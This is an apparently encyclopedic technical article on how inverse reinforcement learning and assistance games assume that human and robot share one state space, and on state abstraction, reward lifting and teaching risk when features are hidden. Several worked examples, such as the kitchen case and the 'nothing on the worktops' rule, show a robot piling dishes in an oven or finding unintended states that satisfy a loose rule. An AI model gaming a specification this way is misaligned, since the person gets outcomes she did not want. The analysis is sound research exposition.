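# Shared-state assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

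## What inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games assume about states

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. A system watches someone drive a car or steer a robot arm and searches for a reward function, a rule that scores situations, that would explain the behaviour. An assistance game turns this into a two-player problem in which a human knows the reward function and an AI system, usually called the robot, has to help without knowing it at the start. Researchers study both because people find it hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can optimise.

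Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games normally assume that the human and the machine describe the world with the same set of states, and that the human's reward is a function of those states. This shared-state assumption is easy to miss because it is part of the notation and authors rarely discuss it.

### States, actions and rewards

The notation comes from the Markov decision process (MDP), a decision problem with five main parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, dynamics T(s′ | s, a) that give the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Each state in S, the state space, represents a situation, and situations that differ only in ways no state records share one state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has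 to include whatever matters from the past.

A person is in a hall with two doors, one to a kitchen and one to a garden. The states are hall, kitchen and garden, and the actions are to try one door or the other. The garden door always opens, but the kitchen door sticks one time in five, leaving her in the hall. The problem ends when she reaches either place, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Reaching the kitchen gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and the best policy here is to keep trying the kitchen door. Its value V satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V), so V is about 0.88. Q\*(s, a) usually denotes the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In the hall, Q\* is 0.88 for the kitchen door and 0 for the garden door.

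IRL infers a reward from a policy, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the answer is seldom unique. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

### Inferring a reward from noisy choices

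People also make mistakes, so many IRL methods assume only that better actions are more likely. The common version is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′.

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices become nearly perfect. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined a likelihood of this form with a prior over reward functions, so each observed choice updates the probabilities of the reward functions by Bayes' rule.

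In the hall example, the learner considers two candidate rewards. "Coffee" assigns a reward of 1 to the kitchen, and "fresh air" assigns a reward of 1 to the garden. The learner initially gives each candidate a probability of 0.5 and uses β = 2. A person who wants coffee tries the kitchen door with probability 0.85, and a person who wants fresh air tries it with probability 0.19. Seeing her try the kitchen door once raises the probability of "coffee" from 0.5 to 0.82, and a second try raises it to 0.95.

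These figures depend on what the model counts as a separate option. Suppose it lists pushing the kitchen door with the left hand and pushing it with the right hand as two actions. A noisy chooser who wants fresh air now has two ways to push that door by mistake, so one push raises the probability of "coffee" only to 0.75, even though the person is the same in both calculations. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) avoids this artefact in a block-building task where the human does not care where the structure stands or which way it faces. The paper merges all states that differ only in position or rotation on the ground, then merges the actions that produce equivalent changes. The choice of states therefore affects the inference, because it determines which actions count as the same.

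Listing a reward for every state becomes impractical in large problems. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) instead writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · f(s). A feature is a measurable property of a state. For highway driving, f(s) might record whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The designer supplies f, so only the weights w are unknown.

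This form makes policies easy to compare. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average, and the policy's value is w · μ(π). With the features "coffee" and "fresh air", always trying the kitchen door gives μ = (0.88, 0) and taking the garden door gives (0, 0.9). Someone who gives each feature a weight of one half gets 0.44 from the first policy and 0.45 from the second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. The value of such a policy is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1, so the learner can do about as well as the expert without finding the true weights.

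The guarantee holds for rewards that the features can express. Abbeel and Ng also considered a true reward that the features cannot fully express, R(s) = w · f(s) + ε(s), and showed that performance falls short of the expert's by an amount that grows only in proportion to the largest error term. But ε(s) is still a function of s, so the bound covers a property of the state that the designer left out of the features, but not something missing from the state itself. Abbeel and Ng come close to this problem in a footnote, where they suggest that the true reward in driving is perhaps "personal happiness" and that the practical problem is how to write happiness as a function of the problem's states.

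Linear rewards remain the usual choice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes a linear reward with a feature map that the learner knows in advance. It addresses the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, in which demonstrations in a single environment are consistent with several rewards. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve this ambiguity. The paper's method lets the learner choose the dynamics, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. All the environments share the same states, actions and features, so more demonstrations can distinguish between two rewards on S but cannot supply a reward that no function on S expresses.

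### The assistance game

IRL treats the human as acting alone while a learner watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) raised two objections to this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that learns that a person wants coffee should fetch it for her, not start wanting coffee itself. And a person who knows that a robot is learning may do better to teach it than to make coffee as efficiently as she can.

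The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game is the basic form of an assistance game. It consists of a set of world states S, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, dynamics T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that depend on both actions, a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor. The human sees θ at the start, but the robot does not. Both receive the same reward at every step, so both gain when the human reveals θ and the robot learns it.

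In an example from the same paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. The state consists of the round and the numbers of paperclips and staples the human owns. The human moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignored the robot would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. A robot that expected such a human would infer only that θ is below one half, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she earns 0.02 less on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

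This definition uses a single set of states, S, throughout. The dynamics describe transitions between states in S, and the reward depends on a state in S, the two actions, and θ. Both players observe the current state at each step, and both policies take the history of states and past actions as input. The human's policy also takes θ, which is the only private information in the game.

In a general cooperative game with private information, each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. Because only θ is private here, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a single-decision-maker problem with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, the size of the state space times the number of possible parameters. An optimal pair of policies can then depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The reduced problem can still be very hard, but it is far easier than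 the general one.

The robot is thus uncertain only about which function on S the human has in mind, and it cannot express doubt about S itself. Suppose the human's stapler takes only one size of staple. The state counts staples without recording their sizes, so every θ assigns the same value to 90 useless staples as to 90 good ones. If she then avoids making staples because she has only the wrong size of wire, the robot will conclude that she prefers paperclips.

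A decade later the definition has hardly changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human move first in each step, but they keep one state space and a prior that both players know, and the human and robot share the same merged states in their block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses no states. Human and assistant play repeated rounds with a reward r(a_H, a_A; θ), where θ represents the human's preference in that round. Even here the reward is a function of things that both players name the same way, in this case their actions.

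### States, dynamics and observations

Two parties can share a state space and still disagree about the dynamics. A driver skidding on an icy road may describe the situation by position and speed, as the car's software does, but be wrong about what the brakes will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, point out that most IRL algorithms assume the user's internal dynamics match the real ones. Their method first estimates the internal dynamics from tasks with known rewards. To help with a new task, it predicts the next state the user expects from a control input, then picks the action whose real outcome is closest to it. In a study of 12 people playing the game Lunar Lander, the estimated dynamics explained their actions better than the real dynamics did. The method can compare the user's expected distribution over next states with the real one only because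 both are defined over the same state space S.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that even mild errors in the assumed dynamics can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. In their formulation, an IRL problem may or may not take the dynamics as known, but the sets of states and actions generally have to be known. A footnote explains that this is because a policy is a map from states to actions.

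A person can have the right list of possible situations and the right expectations about each, and still be unable to observe which one she is in. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) models an agent that receives partial information about the world state, forms a belief about it and acts on that belief. The method infers both the agent's reward and the dynamics the agent assumes. Partially observable assistance games similarly model two players who receive different observations of the same underlying state.

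Early statements of IRL separated the agent's sensory inputs from the learner's model of the environment. Ramachandran and Amir quote Stuart Russell's 1998 definition, in which the learner receives measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, along with a model of the environment. Their own version for MDPs omits the sensory inputs. The data are pairs (s, a), each meaning that the agent was in state s and took action a. The learner takes the label s from its own model and treats it as the situation the agent was responding to.

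Agreement on dynamics also does not guarantee that the states are adequate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next word or word fragment, and the dynamics append it to the text. These dynamics are known exactly, so developers only have to learn the reward, which they do from human data. But a reader may want the text to be true, and the state is the same whether the text is true or false.

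### How the sharing can fail

Some authors call the state space an ontology, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) does in passing. The word fits because a disagreement about states is a disagreement about what kinds of situations and things exist.

The human's model may be coarser than the machine's. Someone who asks a household robot to tidy the living room may think of the room as tidy or untidy, while the robot's map holds the position of every object. "Tidy" then covers a vast number of detailed states, including those in which the car keys are in a drawer where nobody will look for them. An abstraction map, a function that assigns each detailed state to a coarse one, specifies which arrangements count as tidy, but the person has never had to compare those arrangements with each other. Coarseness does no harm in the block-building task, where the merged states are interchangeable,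 but the tidy arrangements of a living room differ in ways that matter to the person.

In other cases the agent's state omits something the reward depends on. Suppose a parent takes the longer road home because the baby is asleep and the shorter road has speed bumps. A navigation system records features such as distance, speed limits and traffic, but not the baby or the speed bumps. IRL can explain the choice of the slower route only in terms of the recorded features, so it may infer that the driver likes wide roads. The reward may also depend on an earlier event that left no trace in the current state.

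Sometimes neither the person's model nor the machine's is a simplified version of the other. Suppose a person sorts clothes by occasion, such as work or the gym, while a washing machine's program sorts them by fabric and colour. Her work and gym clothes both include cotton shirts, and her gym clothes also include polyester, so each of these groups overlaps with several of the machine's, and cotton is split across several of hers. "Have something ready for work on Monday" is a simple goal in her terms but has no exact counterpart in the machine's. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a learned reward remains a useful basis when a second agent's problem has some additional states, but that case is milder because the original states are still there.

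Finally, the human's model may contain things that do not exist. Suppose a football fan wears the same unwashed socks to every match to protect the team's luck. A domestic robot can represent the socks, the matches and the scores, but an accurate model has no variable for how much luck is left. If the fan cares about luck only as a way to win matches, the reward depends on results and the fan is mistaken about the dynamics. If the fan wants to preserve the luck for its own sake, the reward depends on a quantity that exists neither in the robot's model nor in the world.

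False beliefs about dynamics cannot always be clearly separated from false beliefs about what exists. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic finding that people's judgements about projectiles fit the old theory of impetus better than Newton's laws, and they treat this as a wrong belief about dynamics. That description fits someone who merely expects a thrown ball to slow down too soon. But if someone thinks of impetus as a substance that the throw puts into the ball and that then runs out, that person would count the amount remaining as part of the ball's state.

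## A reward written for a coarse model and used in a detailed one

A person may think of a room only as tidy or untidy, while a robot tracks every object in it. Their models are compatible because each of the robot's states belongs to exactly one of the person's states. Reinforcement learning researchers have a theory of such pairs of models, called state abstraction, which they developed to shrink problems that are too large to solve. The theory describes what a coarse model can leave out when someone builds it from a detailed one, and it also helps explain what can go wrong when the coarse model is one a person already had.

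### Building a coarse model from a detailed one

The detailed model is the ground model, with states S_G, dynamics T_G and reward R_G. The abstraction map φ sorts the ground states into cells, one for each coarse state. Starre (2025), in *Lost in abstraction*, gives the example of a robot that carries coffee to a researcher across a three-by-three grid. In any row, the robot should move right until it reaches the last column and then hand over the coffee. If φ keeps the column and drops the row, nine ground states become three coarse ones and the robot can still do the task equally well.

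Starre then puts a bin on the middle square. The robot can no longer move right from the middle row of the first column, though it still can from the top and bottom rows. The coarse model has a single state for the whole column, so it needs a single probability that a move to the right will succeed, and this depends on how likely the robot is to be in each row. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, handle this by giving each ground state g a weight ω(g) between 0 and 1, with the weights in each cell adding up to 1. The coarse reward and dynamics are then weighted averages:

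R_C(c, a) = Σ ω(g) R_G(g, a)

T_C(c′ | c, a) = Σ ω(g) Σ T_G(g′ | g, a)

Here g runs over the ground states in cell c, and g′ over those in cell c′. If the three rows have equal weights and moves otherwise always succeed, a move to the right from the first column succeeds with probability 2/3, although the probability in each individual row is either 1 or 0.

Abel and colleagues allow any weights that add up to 1 in each cell, but Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, found benefits in taking the weights from the invariant distribution of an appropriate policy. This distribution is the share of time the policy spends in each state in the long run.

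### Which differences a coarse model can ignore

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguished five types of abstraction by what the states in a cell must have in common. The strictest, bisimulation, allows two states in the same cell only if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving into each cell. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the name to the idea that two bisimilar models can simulate each other, so an agent can do in one whatever it can do in the other. In an example from *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), a bisimulation groups views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignores the wallpaper. The rows in Starre's grid are bisimilar until the bin is added.

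An agent can plan with bisimilar cells without losing optimal control, and researchers still use bisimulation to simplify the world models that neural networks learn, as in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026). But detailed models often contain few states that match so exactly. The other four types have weaker requirements, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises what each guarantees. The last column of the table covers learners that see only coarse states and use Q-learning, a method that estimates Q\* from experience.

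| What the states in a cell share | Is the best coarse policy optimal in the ground model? | What Q-learning on coarse states gives |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between cells (bisimulation) | Yes | An optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | An optimal policy |
| The optimal value of every action, Q\* | Yes | An optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Yes | An optimal policy, though the estimates may never settle |
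| The best action only | Not always | Sometimes a suboptimal policy |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the weaker types with a grid world whose state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Two of the actions only raise the colour or the counter, and both carry a penalty. The penalty for raising the colour grows with the colour's number, so an abstraction that preserves Q\* has to keep X, Y and the colour. One that preserves the best action and its value can drop the colour, because raising it is never the best action. One that preserves only the best action needs only X, but an agent that plans with X alone ends up with a suboptimal policy. Two states can have the same best action but very different values, and a planner that merges them cannot determine which one to try to reach.

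### How much an approximate abstraction can lose

Abel and colleagues also let a cell contain states that are merely similar. In their main case, two states can share a cell if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best coarse policy then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

of value from any ground state.

The proof starts from the coarse model, which averages over states whose Q-values differ by at most ε. This averaging introduces an error of up to ε, and each further step of planning can add another of that size. Later errors are discounted, so the total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). An agent comparing two actions may overrate the worse one and underrate the better one, each by up to this amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent might make such a mistake at every step, so its total discounted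 loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, and the highest possible value is 10. At ε = 0.05, the bound reaches 10 and guarantees nothing. Abel and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their experiments, where the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.025. The coarse models they show use ε = 0.03 for a taxi task and ε = 0.5 for a randomly generated MDP. These models may still work well, since the bound describes the worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

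Computing Q\* requires solving the ground problem, which the designer often hoped to avoid. A designer can instead group states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε. Abel and colleagues' bound on the resulting loss grows with the number of ground states. With 1,000 ground states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, it allows a loss of about 1,800 when the highest possible value is 10. Starre gives a version that depends on the number of coarse states. With five coarse states and the same γ and ε, the loss is at most 0.92.

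Some loss is unavoidable in general. Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) showed in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* that for every tolerance between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which the best coarse policy is not optimal in the ground model.

### Lifting a reward

In all of these results, someone knows the ground reward and uses it to decide which states to group together. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) sets three aims for an abstraction: it should still allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and make planning or learning faster. A person already has the map φ, which she did not derive from a known ground reward, and a reward over coarse states. The robot needs a reward for its ground states.

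The obvious way to get one is to give each ground state the reward of the coarse state it belongs to:

R_G(s) = R_C(φ(s)).

Giving each ground state the reward of its cell is called lifting the reward. If a designer lifts a coarse reward and then averages it over each cell, the result is the original coarse reward, whatever weights the average uses. But if the designer averages a ground reward and then lifts the result, every state in a cell gets the cell's average, and any differences within the cell are lost.

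Suppose a woman thinks of her kitchen as either tidy or untidy. She values a home-cooked meal at 10, and she also cares about effort. Her coarse state "tidy" covers two states in her robot's model. In one, the dishes are in the cupboards. Putting them there takes effort valued at −1, and a meal follows with probability 0.9. In the other, the dishes are piled in the oven. That takes effort valued at only −0.1, but she usually gives up on cooking when she finds the oven full, so a meal follows with probability 0.1. There is no discounting.

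In the past she tidied the kitchen herself, putting the dishes away 95% of the time and piling them in the oven the other 5%, when guests were at the door. Her coarse model uses these frequencies as weights. A meal follows a tidy kitchen with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the value of "tidy" is 8.6 before she subtracts the effort.

The robot can lift the reward from her model, so that each ground state with a meal in it is worth 10, and then plan with its own detailed dynamics. Or it can lift the value from her model and treat every ground state with a tidy kitchen as worth 8.6.

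| Way of tidying | Effort | Chance of a meal | Total if the robot lifts the reward | Total if the robot lifts the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put away | 1 | 0.9 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 8.6 − 1 = 7.6 |
| Piled in the oven | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 8.6 − 0.1 = 8.5 |

The robot that lifts the reward puts the dishes away, while the one that lifts the value piles them in the oven. The second robot expects a value of 8.5, but the woman gets 0.9. Her estimate was accurate for the mix of tidy kitchens she used to produce, but the robot applied it to just one kitchen from that mix.

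A more cautious estimate would not help. Starre reviews planning methods that replace a single transition probability with an interval and plan for the worst case. In the kitchen, the interval for a meal runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so the worst-case value of "tidy" is 1. Piling is then worth 0.9 and putting away is worth 0, so the robot still piles. Any single value for "tidy" applies equally to both actions, so they differ only in effort.

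In both tidy states of the kitchen, the best next step is to start cooking, so the woman's category "tidy" preserves the best action. It does not preserve that action's value, which is 9 in one state and 1 in the other. Her category is therefore the weakest type in the table of abstraction types, and the only one for which planning in the coarse model can go wrong. It worked for her because she rarely used the oven.

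Lifting a value can still be useful if the robot uses it to guide its exploration. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, use the optimal value of a coarse model as a potential, Φ(s) = V_C(φ(s)). At each step from s to s′, the learner receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which rewards it for moving towards states that the coarse model rates highly. Over an episode of n steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted extra rewards sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, the first term vanishes and the extra rewards do not change which policy is best.

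The extra rewards can change which policy is best when episodes stop early. If the kitchen episode runs until after dinner, when the potential is zero, the totals for both ways of tidying shift by the same amount, and putting away still scores higher, by 8 to 0.9. If the episode stops as soon as the kitchen is tidy, the potential of 8.6 stays in the total, and piling again scores higher, by 8.5 to 7.6, less the same constant on both sides. Cipollone and colleagues deal with early stopping by training two learners on the same experience. One receives the extra rewards and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the original rewards and supplies the final policy. They proved that the second learner reaches the optimal policy of the ground model, given a suitable learning algorithm. The method therefore still needs a correct ground reward, which in the kitchen has to come from lifting.

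### When lifting a reward is safe

Lifting a reward and replanning works in the kitchen example because the robot knows how the oven affects dinner and because three other conditions hold. The robot cannot confirm any of those three from its own model.

One condition is that φ covers every state the robot can reach. In the mathematics it does so by definition, but a person's map is less complete because she has only sorted the kinds of kitchens she has seen. A robot might leave the dishes on the neighbour's balcony or seal them in a box behind a false wall, and she may have no settled opinion on whether the kitchen would then be tidy. Someone has to extend the map, and a simple rule such as "tidy means nothing on the worktops" would count both outcomes as tidy. Planning makes this worse, since a robot that looks for the easiest way to satisfy the rule will tend to find states that nobody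 had in mind. Cipollone and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that the states that map to a coarse goal are exactly the ground goals.

The woman must also be indifferent between the ground states in a cell, apart from what they lead to. She prefers the cupboards to the oven only because of dinner, which the robot's dynamics account for. Suppose instead that the robot saves effort by stacking iron pans on top of her grandmother's plates. The effort penalty is then 0.8 rather than 1, and a meal still follows with probability 0.9. Under the lifted reward, stacking totals 8.2 and putting things away carefully totals 8, so the robot stacks. If the plates get scratched, and she would count that as a loss of 3, the true total is only 5.2. Replanning cannot reveal this loss, because her coarse reward gives scratched and sound plates the same value. To find out about it,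 the robot would have to show her both cupboards and ask.

Finally, the coarse reward must not stand in for consequences that her model takes for granted. In the example, she cares about the meal. In practice, she might tell the robot that a tidy kitchen is worth 8.6 to her, because in her experience dinner comes with it. If the robot recorded this as a reward, lifted it and replanned with perfect knowledge of ovens, it would still pile the dishes, which would score 8.5 against 7.6 for the alternative, because the reward no longer includes dinner.

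Watching her might not show whether she values tidiness for itself, since she may behave the same way if she only wants dinner. Demonstrations under different dynamics can help, as in the method of Villin and colleagues, but here the useful variation lies within what she treats as a single state. It may be easier to ask whether she would want the kitchen tidy on a day when she is eating out.

The same conditions apply to "meal", which is also a coarse state. If the robot's version of φ maps a bowl of cold tinned soup to "meal", the lifted reward of 10 is no safer than the lifted value of "tidy".

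### Why coarse dynamics change with the agent's behaviour

The woman's figure of 0.86 was correct for her kitchen while she tidied it herself. If w is the share of tidy kitchens in which the dishes are put away, the chance that a meal follows a tidy kitchen is 0.1 + 0.8w. With her habits, w was 0.95. If a robot always puts the dishes in the oven, w is 0 and the chance of a meal falls from 0.86 to 0.1, even though a full oven affects dinner just as it did before.

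The usual proofs of accurate learning do not guarantee that the robot will learn from this. In *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) studied agents that act in a ground model but observe only coarse states. They showed that the proofs do not carry over to this setting because they rely on independent samples. In their counterexample, cell A contains states 1 and 2, cell B contains state 3, and cell C contains state 4. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, and state 2 has these probabilities reversed. B always leads back to state 1, and C always leads back to state 2. If the agent starts in state 1, its second move out of A goes to B with probability 0.52, but that probability is 0.6 if the first move also went to B. The coarse state alone is therefore not enough to predict the next one, even though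 the agent has only one action and its policy never changes.

Starre and colleagues nevertheless proved that the agent can learn an accurate coarse model. Their proof uses an inequality for martingales, which requires only that each new error average zero given the past. In the learned model, each ground state's weight is its share of the agent's visits so far, so the weights change as the policy changes.

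A robot that sees only "tidy" and "untidy" would therefore learn a coarse model that is accurate for its own habits. After enough evenings with a full oven, it would lower the value of "tidy" from 8.6 to 1. It would then compare 0.9 for piling with 0 for putting away, and keep piling. It could not tell from this model that putting the dishes away leads to more dinners, because it records both outcomes under the same state. To learn that, it has to separate the two states, as its ground model already does.

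Bisimulation avoids the problem. If every state in a cell has the same chance of leading to each other cell, the weights drop out of the average, so the agent's habits no longer matter. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this is a severe restriction, since the coarse model must remain Markov under every policy. Everyday categories seldom have to meet this standard, because people use them under a narrow range of policies, mostly their own.

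The woman's categories may also change. After a few weeks of full ovens, she would probably start checking the oven before calling the kitchen tidy. That would change the map φ, and a robot still using the old map would be lifting rewards from a category she no longer used.

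## A learner that cannot see the features its teacher cares about

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matching an expert's feature expectations assumes that the learner and expert use the same features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies what happens when they don't. For example, a person teaching a self-driving car may judge driving by high-level features, while the car has only the data from its cameras and distance sensors.

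In Haug and colleagues' model, the true reward is R(s) = w · f(s), where w is a weight vector of length 1 and f gives the features, which the teacher knows. The learner sees M f(s) instead, where M is a matrix they call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, M keeps some of the features and drops the rest. Learner and teacher share the same states and dynamics, so the learner can plan as well as the teacher can, but it cannot represent a reward that depends on what M removes.

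### Good demonstrations that teach badly

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at each step. Each cell has a feature that records whether the agent is in it, but the learner sees only the central cell's feature. The learner can therefore measure only how often a policy visits the centre. With a discount factor of 0.9, four policies compare as follows.

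| Policy | Discounted visits to the centre | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Go right, then alternate between cells 4 and 5 (optimal) | 0.54 | 6.2 |
| Go left, then alternate between cells 1 and 2 | 0.54 | −6.2 |
| Go to the centre, then alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.1 |
| Go to the centre, then alternate between cells 2 and 3 | 4.65 | −2.1 |

If the teacher demonstrates the optimal policy, the learner looks for a policy with 0.54 visits to the centre and may choose the mirror image, which is the worst of the four. More demonstrations only make the estimate of 0.54 more precise. If the teacher demonstrates the third policy, the worst match is worth −2.1 rather than −6.2, so a teacher who wants to limit the damage should demonstrate a policy that earns only a third as much as the optimal one. This helps only in the worst case. A learner that chose between the two matching policies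 with equal probability would average zero either way.

### Teaching risk

Some changes in the features make no difference to what the learner sees. These are the vectors v with Mv = 0, which together form the kernel of M. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as the most that such a change, of length at most 1, can add to the true reward:

ρ(M) = max w · v, over all v with Mv = 0 and |v| ≤ 1.

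Geometrically, ρ is the length of the projection of w onto the kernel, or the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if nothing hidden from the learner affects the reward, and 1 if w lies in the kernel.

In the row of cells, w is (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1)/√2.5. When the learner sees only the central cell, the kernel contains every vector whose middle entry is zero, including w, so the risk is 1. If the teacher also reveals the two end cells, only the entries for cells 2 and 4 remain hidden, and the risk falls to √((0.25 + 0.25)/2.5) = √0.2, or about 0.45.

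Theorem 1 of the paper turns this number into a guarantee. Suppose the learner's policy π_L matches the teacher's policy π_T to within ε in the learner's view, so that |M(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))| < ε. Then the true values of the two policies differ by less than

ε/σ(M) + ρ(M) · D.

D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The number σ(M) is the smallest factor by which M scales a vector perpendicular to the kernel, so it is small if the learner sees some feature only faintly. The proof divides the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a part the learner can see and a part it cannot. The visible part has length less than ε/σ(M), and since w has length 1, it changes the value by no more than that. The hidden part has length at most D and changes the value by at most ρ(M) per unit of length.

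The bound can be pessimistic because it ignores the dynamics. Once the learner can see the end cells, it can match the optimal policy's visits exactly only by following that policy. The optimal policy never steps into cell 1 and crosses the centre only on its way right, and no other policy matches its visits to both. The gap is then zero, even though the risk is still 0.45.

### Choosing which feature to teach

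If the teacher could teach any feature, it would teach w · f(s), which is the reward itself, and the teaching risk would drop to zero at once. Haug and colleagues assume that only a fixed list of features is teachable, perhaps because each one requires a new sensor or has to make sense to a human learner. In each round of their algorithm, TRGREEDY, the teacher adds the feature from the list that lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner then trains a policy to match the teacher's demonstrations on the features it can now see.

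If the list for the row of cells contains only single cells, TRGREEDY starts with an end cell, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.77. Cell 2 or cell 4 would lower it only to 0.95. The list could also include a feature that is −1 in every cell left of the centre and 1 in every cell right of it. This feature alone would lower the risk to 0.32, further than both end cells together, because it points in nearly the same direction as w.

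The experiments used larger grids divided into square blocks, with one feature per block. On a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features, Haug and colleagues drew five random worldviews for each number of visible dimensions from 1 to 100. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well even when the risk was high, especially with little discounting, because a learner that discounts little only needs to know where some rewarding place is, even a distant one. On a 10-by-10 grid with a few valuable blocks and a few obstacles, TRGREEDY usually taught one of those blocks first.

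They also compared three ways of choosing from 70 random features, averaged over 100 grids. TRGREEDY clearly beat random choice. A third method, which simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature and chose the best one, did slightly better than TRGREEDY but took far longer to run. It also requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm, while TRGREEDY requires only the kernel of M.

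### Whether teachers know what the learner can see

Even the kernel of M is a lot for a teacher to know. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked 87 people online to teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. For some participants, the learner had no feature for shape, so it could never learn the second rule.

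These participants overestimated how well the learner understood the outer ring. Their estimates became much more accurate when, before each demonstration, the learner moved towards the bin it expected. Everyone taught without this feedback first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The feedback also led people to give more examples, because they kept trying to teach the shape rule until they realised the learner could not learn it. The learner's final accuracy fell with the feedback.

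A teacher can also realise that a learner fails on the outer ring without knowing which feature it lacks. In simulations, Huang and colleagues found that an ideal teacher could identify the missing feature from the feedback, but they had given that teacher a list of possible learners that included the real one.

### How a robot can notice that a feature is missing

The learner may be better able to notice the problem. In the row of cells, a learner that valued the centre would visit it 4.65 times, and one that disliked it would visit 0.2 times. The optimal policy visits it 0.54 times, which fits neither, so the teacher looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express except the one that is zero everywhere. Haug and colleagues proved more generally that, under a technical condition on the set of possible feature expectations, a truly optimal policy looks suboptimal to the learner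 whenever the teaching risk is above zero.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector built on the same idea. Most methods that use the Boltzmann model fix β, the person's reliability, in advance, but here the robot infers it together with the reward weights θ. If some θ explains what the person did, the robot infers that θ and a high β. If none does, the person's actions look random, and β comes out low for every θ. The robot keeps θ at length 1, because doubling θ and halving β would otherwise give the same predictions.

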